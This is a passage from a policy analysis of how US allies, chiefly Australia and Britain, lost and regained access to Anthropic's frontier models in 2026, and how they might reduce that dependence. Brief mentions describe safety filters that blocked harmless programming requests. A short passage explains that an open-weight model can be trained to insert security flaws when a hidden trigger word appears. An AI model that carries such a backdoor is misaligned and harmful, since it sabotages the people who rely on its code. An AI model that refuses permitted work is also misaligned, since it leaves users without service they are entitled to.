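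Officials may not have known this on June 12, and a short pause while they investigated was defensible. The rule about nationality is much harder to defend. A jailbreak works equally well for users of any nationality, but the order, as written, cut off an Australian engineer working on defense while leaving access to an American criminal who could be an attacker. Barring foreigners would make more sense if the government had evidence that a foreign state was about to use the method, but it published none.

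Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Other allies objected mainly to the way Washington had acted. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries that would get future models. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, spoke more mildly of "teething problems". Trump replied to Europe that the United States leads "everybody by a lot" and that Europe is losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs.

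There is a good argument for releasing such models in tiers. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Early access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool. A supplier can also give vetted users a version that refuses fewer requests, which would be risky to sell to everyone.

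By the same argument, a delay hurts an ally. If the head start lasts six months, or about 180 days, an ally that waits 56 days loses nearly a third of it. The ally still benefits when American companies repair widely used products such as Windows. But those companies are unlikely to examine the control software of an Australian water utility, so that work can't start until the Australians have access.

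RUSI accepts the case for tiers but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how someone in the wrong tier can appeal. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when European officials may demand access to a model. That criticism seems right because an ally can't plan around a rule it isn't allowed to read, though some details of a model's abilities may have to stay secret.

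### Australia's access during the year

Australia is a member of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that the United States has with four English-speaking allies, so it should be near the front of any queue. Its experience in 2026 was uneven:

| Period in 2026 | Fable, on general sale | Mythos, for approved organisations |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 to June 2 | Not yet released | No |
| June 2 to June 12 | From June 9 | Mythos Preview, once approved |
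| June 12 to July 1 | No | No Mythos 5, and Mythos Preview is unclear |
| July 1 to September 18 | Yes | Not at first, and the date of return is not public |
| Since September 18 | Yes | Probably, at least for the main cyber agency |

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which defends government networks and collects foreign intelligence, published advice about frontier models two days after the April announcement. It did not yet have access to the model that had prompted the advice. Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies, and a government spokesperson said later that month that Australia was working with the company to learn of new vulnerabilities (The Star's *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026)). ASD did not directly answer when Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, asked whether it had sought access.

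Australia got access to Claude Mythos Preview on June 2 (June 3 local time), after 56 days. iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia* reports that access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or run important systems. The ban followed ten days later. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which should have included Mythos Preview, but in early July Information Age reported that Australian agencies had regained access to Fable and not Mythos.

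On September 18 ASD's director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry that the agency had "the most advanced frontier models available". If those included Mythos, and if the June ban had also cut off the preview, the second gap in access lasted between 20 and 98 days. Australian cyber defenders would then have had some form of Mythos for 10 to 88 of the 164 days since its announcement, or possibly fewer because approval took time. If they kept the preview throughout, they would have had access for 108 days, but to an older version.

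Bradshaw's statement seems to conflict with Anthropic's terms. tbreak (2026), a technology site in the Emirates, reported that on September 1 the company had released Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of US organisations". Either ASD had an exception, or "available" meant available to Australia. Bradshaw also said that this access depended entirely on a digital connection with the United States. She said ASD learned about abnormal behaviour by AI agents largely from the media and from voluntary conversations.

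The Department of Defence was more worried about losing access. Its chief AI and information officer, Chris Crozier, told the same hearing that it couldn't work with offshore technology where "someone can have a bad day and turn it off" (Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026)). A shutoff had already happened in June without anyone at the supplier wanting it.

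### The terms by December

Anthropic widened access over the autumn, partly by giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August 21, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and get back a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the risk comes from direct access. The tool helps an ally find flaws in code it owns, but a team that wants to attack its own network to test the defences needs the model itself.

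In October Anthropic introduced several tiers of access for security teams. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, but cyber defenders and life scientists must pass vetting to use Mythos 5.2. The terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* don't mention nationality, so an allied agency can apply. However, they don't guarantee continued access if the US government objects, and Anthropic could hardly offer such a guarantee.

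### How an ally would notice a weaker version

Published test scores could lead an ally with Fable to underestimate what it is missing. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. The scores differ only because of the few tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. For cybersecurity, where the gap should be widest, Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2.

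An average score hides a loss concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, 40 of which involve writing an exploit. The full version of a model solves three-quarters of the exploit tasks and three-quarters of the rest, so it scores 75 percent. The restricted version refuses all 40 exploit tasks but is otherwise identical, so it scores 72 percent. For an ally that wants the model to write exploits, the relevant change is the drop from 30 solved tasks to none.

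The restrictions can also block the work an ally needs. Fable 5.1 could look for flaws in source code, but it refused to scan compiled programs, the form of software a computer runs. The operator of an old power station often has only the compiled program, because the manufacturer kept the source code or no longer exists. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that was an average over all users. A team whose job is testing networks would trigger them far more often.

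Users get a notice when Fable blocks a request. Gupta describes a less visible possibility, a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows the model's responses, makes them less accurate or substitutes an older model. She gives no example of a supplier doing this to an ally. It would be hard to prove, because overloaded servers and a badly adjusted filter have much the same effects. When Fable 5 returned in July, for instance, its new filter blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic announced the change, but an ally that had tested the model in June and later checked only its name would have been relying on outdated results.

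To detect a decline, an ally can keep a large collection of tasks from its own work and run some of them every month, recording the success rate, refusals and response times. The monthly sample has to be large because scores vary by chance. If a model's true success rate is 80 percent, its score on 20 new tasks can easily differ by 25 percentage points from one month to the next, but with 200 tasks this variation falls to about 8 points. The tasks should also look like ordinary work, because the supplier may be able to see them and could treat an obvious test differently.

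An ally can't tell from monthly tests whether its version was weaker than the American one from the start. To find out, it needs an American agency to run the same tasks on the American version and share the results, including the refusals. The agency may decline, since the comparison would show what the United States is keeping for itself. In that case, the ally should assume its version is weaker and plan its defences around the version it has tested.

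## How an ally can reduce its dependence

An ally can't afford to replace American AI entirely, but it can limit how much important work stops when a model becomes unavailable. Its government should list every function that uses AI, find out how long each could continue with a weaker model or none, and choose a remedy for each. A single remedy for everything would waste money on office work and might still leave the most urgent functions exposed.

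### Finding out what would stop

The list has to include AI inside products that a ministry bought for other reasons. A contractor's maintenance software may send questions to a hosted American model without anyone in the ministry knowing. The Pentagon took more than half a year to replace Claude, partly because engineers had to find each use.

For an imaginary medium-sized ally, the list might look like this:

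| Function | How long it can run with no AI | How long with a model a year old | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine reports | Months | Indefinitely | None needed |
| Scheduling supplies | Days | Indefinitely | Ordinary planning software and an open-weight model |
| Translating and sorting intercepted messages | Days, then a growing backlog | A year or more | Open-weight model on national hardware |
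| Recognising incoming drones | Minutes | Until the enemy changes its drones | Software stored in the air-defence system, which local engineers can retrain |
| Finding flaws in the electricity grid's software | Weeks | Weeks | Guaranteed access to the best model, and a second supplier |

An ally needs the newest model only to search for flaws, because attackers' models keep improving and an older model will miss flaws that theirs can find. It can keep using older models for other work, since a model that translated Russian well last year, for example, can still do so.

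Staff may overestimate how well they could manage without AI, especially if the people who used to do the work by hand have left. A ministry can test this by switching the model off for two days during an exercise, then repeating the exercise with a weaker model.

### Promises and second suppliers

The main remedies protect against different failures:

| Remedy | Cost | Capability lost | What it covers | What it doesn't cover |
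|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access guaranteed by treaty or contract | Low | None | Long delays and arbitrary withdrawal | A government that breaks its promise |
| Several American suppliers | Low to moderate | Little | A dispute or breakdown at one company | An order to all American companies |
| Copy of a supplier's model on national hardware | Moderate to high | Grows as the copy ages | Sudden withdrawal and cut cables | Loss of newer versions |
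| Open-weight model on national hardware | Moderate | Several months of progress, more for cyber work | Sudden withdrawal, cut cables and a supplier's refusal to sell | Hidden flaws in the model |
| National or joint model | High | Often large | Foreign control of the model | Loss of foreign chips |
| Bargaining with scarce goods | Risk of retaliation | None | Deliberate, lasting exclusion | Sudden loss of access |

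A guarantee of access is cheap and doesn't require an ally to give up any capability. The United States Studies Centre wants Australia to press for priority access for trusted allies, or for a system in which their security agencies can use the strongest models for defence. Frazier's *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025) proposes agreements that make sharing the default, so that a government has to justify withholding a technology. Partners that accepted more transparency would get more advanced capabilities.

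Guarantees of access are hard to enforce. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 countries nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. *Locked in*, a paper from the British think tank IPPR, reports that the United States has also asked laboratories to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. Other allies have reason not to rely on goodwill if a close ally with one of the best testing bodies can be refused. An ally might do better to ask for 90 days' notice of any withdrawal of access, which would give it time to move its most important work.

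A second supplier helps if the two are likely to fail at different times. Suppose each is unavailable for 18 days a year. If the failures are independent, both will be down on the same day less than once a year on average. If one government order causes both failures, the ally loses both suppliers for all 18 days. Two American suppliers therefore protect an ally well against a contract dispute with one of them, but hardly at all against a US government order that covers both.

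An ally also needs to be able to change suppliers quickly. On December 2, 2026, Britain awarded the defence company Arondite a £3.1 million contract to let its forces swap AI models without replacing the underlying systems. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the work extends a platform that the Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use. The contract is cheap by defence standards, but each new model will still need testing and security approval.

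### Keeping a model at home

An ally can ask an American laboratory for a copy of a model to run on its own classified network, as the Pentagon does. The copy keeps working if an enemy cuts the undersea cables, and the supplier can't switch it off remotely. But the laboratory may fear that someone will steal the parameters, and Washington may refuse permission. The copy also becomes less useful every month for work such as cyber defence.

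An ally can use open-weight models without such permission. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, considers foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but notes that relying on them may still be a form of dependence. The foreign developer decides whether to publish the next version. Britain is paying the company Doubleword £2 million to give the government 18 months of access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure.

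CSET notes that Chinese models hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models. An ally can run one on an isolated network without sending any data to China. The common objection that Chinese AI sends data to China applies more to apps than to downloaded models. German app stores, for example, face calls to ban DeepSeek's app over data protection.

Isolation doesn't protect against hidden behaviour. A developer can train a model to work normally until a particular word appears, and then to write code with a security flaw. Nobody can reliably rule this out by inspecting the parameters, and testers will miss a trigger they don't think of. An intelligence agency would take this risk if it used a Chinese model to translate intercepted PLA messages, because the model would come from the country it was monitoring.

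The risk of using a Chinese model depends on the task. If a model proposes an impossible supply schedule, a planner can check it against the port's capacity, but a planted flaw in radar software might stay hidden until a war. An ally could reasonably use a Chinese model for the schedule, but should keep it away from weapons, translating secret documents and code that runs on military networks. A weaker model from a friendly country is safer for those tasks, although it needs testing too.

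Buying the hardware and the model together can bring back the dependence. The Chinese company Zhipu sells foreign governments what it calls "sovereign LLM infrastructure", which combines Chinese models with computers on the customer's premises. Before signing such a contract, a government should disconnect the system from the supplier for a month and see whether its own engineers can keep it running.

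### National and joint models

Britain's best-known attempt at a national model is Lumen Sovereign, which the start-up Cosine announced in June 2026 with a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock, BT and HSBC. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) promises a model that can run on a customer's own computers with no outside connection, with a target date of late 2026. Cosine had apparently not released it by early December. The partners signed a memorandum of understanding to help define the model's uses and security rules, but the announcement mentions no orders.

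Cosine's training budget is small for what it calls a frontier model. The plan is for 500,000 hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips, which would cost $1.5 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that training a frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Cosine can spend less because it is enlarging an existing design and continuing its training. The result could be a useful programming model for secret networks, but it is very unlikely to match Mythos.

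France already has a national supplier, Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. This protects the forces if the United States decides to withdraw an American model. The agreement doesn't show how many units use Mistral's models or how well the models work. Mistral is also building its data centres in partnership with Nvidia, an American chipmaker.

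National models still depend on foreign chips because very few countries can make the most advanced ones. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, reports that Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips and that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power. Cosine promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", but its chief executive says in NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* that the project needs Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer built with Nvidia chips. In November the British government invested in Fractile, a company that designs AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), but Fractile's designs still need a factory that can make them.

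Losing access to new chips does harm more slowly than losing access to a hosted model. If the United States stopped selling chips to Britain, the chips already in Isambard-AI would keep working. Britain would struggle to train later models, but it could use its current one throughout a short war, provided it had spare parts and engineers to maintain the software. A national model on foreign chips is therefore a reasonable reserve for a crisis, though a poor basis for long-term independence.

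Several countries could share the cost. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that Britain fund open-source work with European and Commonwealth partners to build something no single ally could afford. Companies are already combining across borders. In September, Cohere (2026), a Canadian AI company, announced an agreement with Germany's Aleph Alpha to form what they call the first transatlantic sovereign AI supplier. Each government in a joint project should hold a complete copy of the model on its own hardware, because a country without one would still depend on a foreign supplier, even if that supplier were Canadian or German instead of American.

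### The European Commission's package

On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed two laws to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology. The Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up the construction of data centres and grade cloud services for public bodies by how free they are from foreign control. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, explains the four levels:

| Level | Whether large American cloud companies could qualify |
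|---|---|
| 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes, through partnerships that a European company majority-owns |
| 3 | Only if the Commission grants an exception |
| 4 | No, because it requires full EU control |

Level 4 would cover defence, national security and critical infrastructure, which account for only about 1 percent of public-sector data. Protecting the most sensitive work first is a sensible way to spend limited money. But the levels grade cloud services, so a defence ministry that moves its data to a level 4 service will still need a strong model to run there.

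The other law, Chips Act 2.0, would support a European factory for the most advanced AI chips. Blancato expects it to increase European chip production only modestly. Europe's share of world production has stayed at 8 to 10 percent since the 1990s, and an earlier law that subsidised factories did little to change this.

The money is also uncertain. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing centres. These are mostly sums the EU hopes to attract from public and private investors.

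Neither law is yet in force. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several European groups support the cloud proposal, while other groups, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo. This is plausible partly because member states would enforce the levels themselves, so American companies could seek contracts in the more lenient states. An allied planner should not count on the package in a crisis during the next few years.

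### Bargaining with scarce goods

Some allies control things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. In principle, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold machines or repairs if Washington cut its allies off from frontier models.

The threat to withhold ASML's lithography machines has serious weaknesses. ASML gets essential parts from the United States, including the light source, so Washington could retaliate by withholding those parts. Many of the machines go to Taiwan, whose chips European data centres also need. The threat would also take effect too slowly, because factories can keep using the machines they have for months or years, while an American supplier can withdraw a hosted model in an evening. It is therefore more useful for discouraging a long exclusion than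 for ending a sudden one. Allies outside the Netherlands would also need a Dutch promise to act on their behalf.

Chatham House thinks energy may be the strongest bargaining asset middle powers have, since data centres need so much of it. The United Arab Emirates used cheap electricity and a promise of large investments to attract a huge OpenAI data centre. It accepted export controls and limits on working with China in return for secure access to American computing power. An ally that offers land and electricity could ask for something more directly useful in a crisis, such as the right to run its own models on part of the data centre.

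IPPR doubts that Britain alone could control an essential part of the supply chain, and recommends that middle powers pool what they have. Joint purchasing is an easier first step than joint threats. A supplier might ignore one small defence ministry that asks for a 90-day notice clause, but it has more reason to accept the clause if ten ministries insist on it.

### What a reserve is worth

Suppose a hosted model is worth 100 units a day to an ally but is unavailable for 18 days a year, the length of the June 2026 ban, while a national model is worth 90 but is always available. In a peaceful year, the hosted model is the better choice because it provides 347 × 100 = 34,700 units, compared with 365 × 90 = 32,850 from the national one.

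If the 18 days fall during a war and each counts fifty times as much, the hosted model still provides 34,700, because it is unavailable on those days. The national model provides 347 × 90 + 18 × 50 × 90 = 112,230. An ally that normally uses the hosted model and keeps the national one in reserve gets 34,700 + 81,000 = 115,700.

The reserve also costs money. The last row assumes a cost of 3,000 units a year:

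| Choice | Peaceful year | Year in which the 18 days fall in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model only | 34,700 | 34,700 |
| National model only, before its cost | 32,850 | 112,230 |
| Hosted model with a national reserve, before its cost | 36,320 | 115,700 |
| Hosted model with a national reserve, after its cost | 33,320 | 112,700 |

Compared with using the hosted model alone, having the reserve leaves the ally 1,380 units worse off in a peaceful year and 78,000 units better off in the war year. The reserve is worth having if the chance of such a war year is above about 1.7 percent, or above 3.7 percent if the hosted model never failed in peacetime.

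The result depends heavily on the assumption that a day in war counts fifty times as much as a day in peace, a ratio nobody can measure. If it counted only five times as much, the chance of war would have to exceed 21 percent. The reserve should therefore cover functions whose value rises sharply in a war, such as sorting intercepted messages, and leave out functions such as processing travel forms.

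The risk of losing access to the model is also probably higher in a war than in peacetime. An enemy may cut the cables. The supplier's government may want the computers for its own forces, or it may oppose the war and want the ally to stop fighting.

The time staff need to switch to the reserve model can matter more than the model's quality. If they need ten days to start using the national model, it helps for only eight of the 18 days and provides 36,000 units instead of 81,000. A much weaker model, worth 60 a day, would provide 54,000 if they could use it immediately. An ally that can fund either a better reserve or regular practice with its current one should probably choose practice.

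### Accepting dependence or hedging

The United States Studies Centre makes a good case that Australia should not build a frontier model. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI, but none had matched the leading American or Chinese models when the centre wrote. Australia has few advantages in training models and could spend the money better on data centres, critical minerals and specialised data. The centre argues that Australia would strengthen its defence and deterrence by getting the best model with the least delay.

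Song and colleagues similarly warn that a country that avoids the best foreign systems will be less able to defend itself. Avoiding them can also be very expensive. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on an open letter from British executives, some of whom may benefit from the spending. Britain plans to spend £298 billion on its armed forces over four years, so £20 billion is more than a quarter of an average year's defence budget. Frazier adds that if many states insist on controlling every part of their AI, they may put military uses first, cooperate less and encourage the arms race they fear.

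An ally has reason to hedge because it can't choose when it loses access to foreign AI, and because having no alternative makes it easier to pressure. George Williamson, who heads Britain's Alan Turing Institute, argues that the country needs its own AI so that it doesn't depend on foreign systems that could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

The argument against an Australian frontier model is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a reserve. The centre itself values domestic investments that give a country more choice and a backup. A reserve only has to keep a few urgent functions running, and an open-weight model can do much of that for a tiny fraction of the price of a frontier model. For most allies, the best policy is to accept dependence for work that needs the newest model or can wait, and to keep a backup for work that can't stop.

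A government with little money should start by finding its hidden uses of AI and negotiating a notice period. It should then put an open-weight model on its own hardware and have staff work with it at least one day a month. After that, a national model is worth considering, preferably built with partners, but only if it also has enough civilian customers to pay for the next version.
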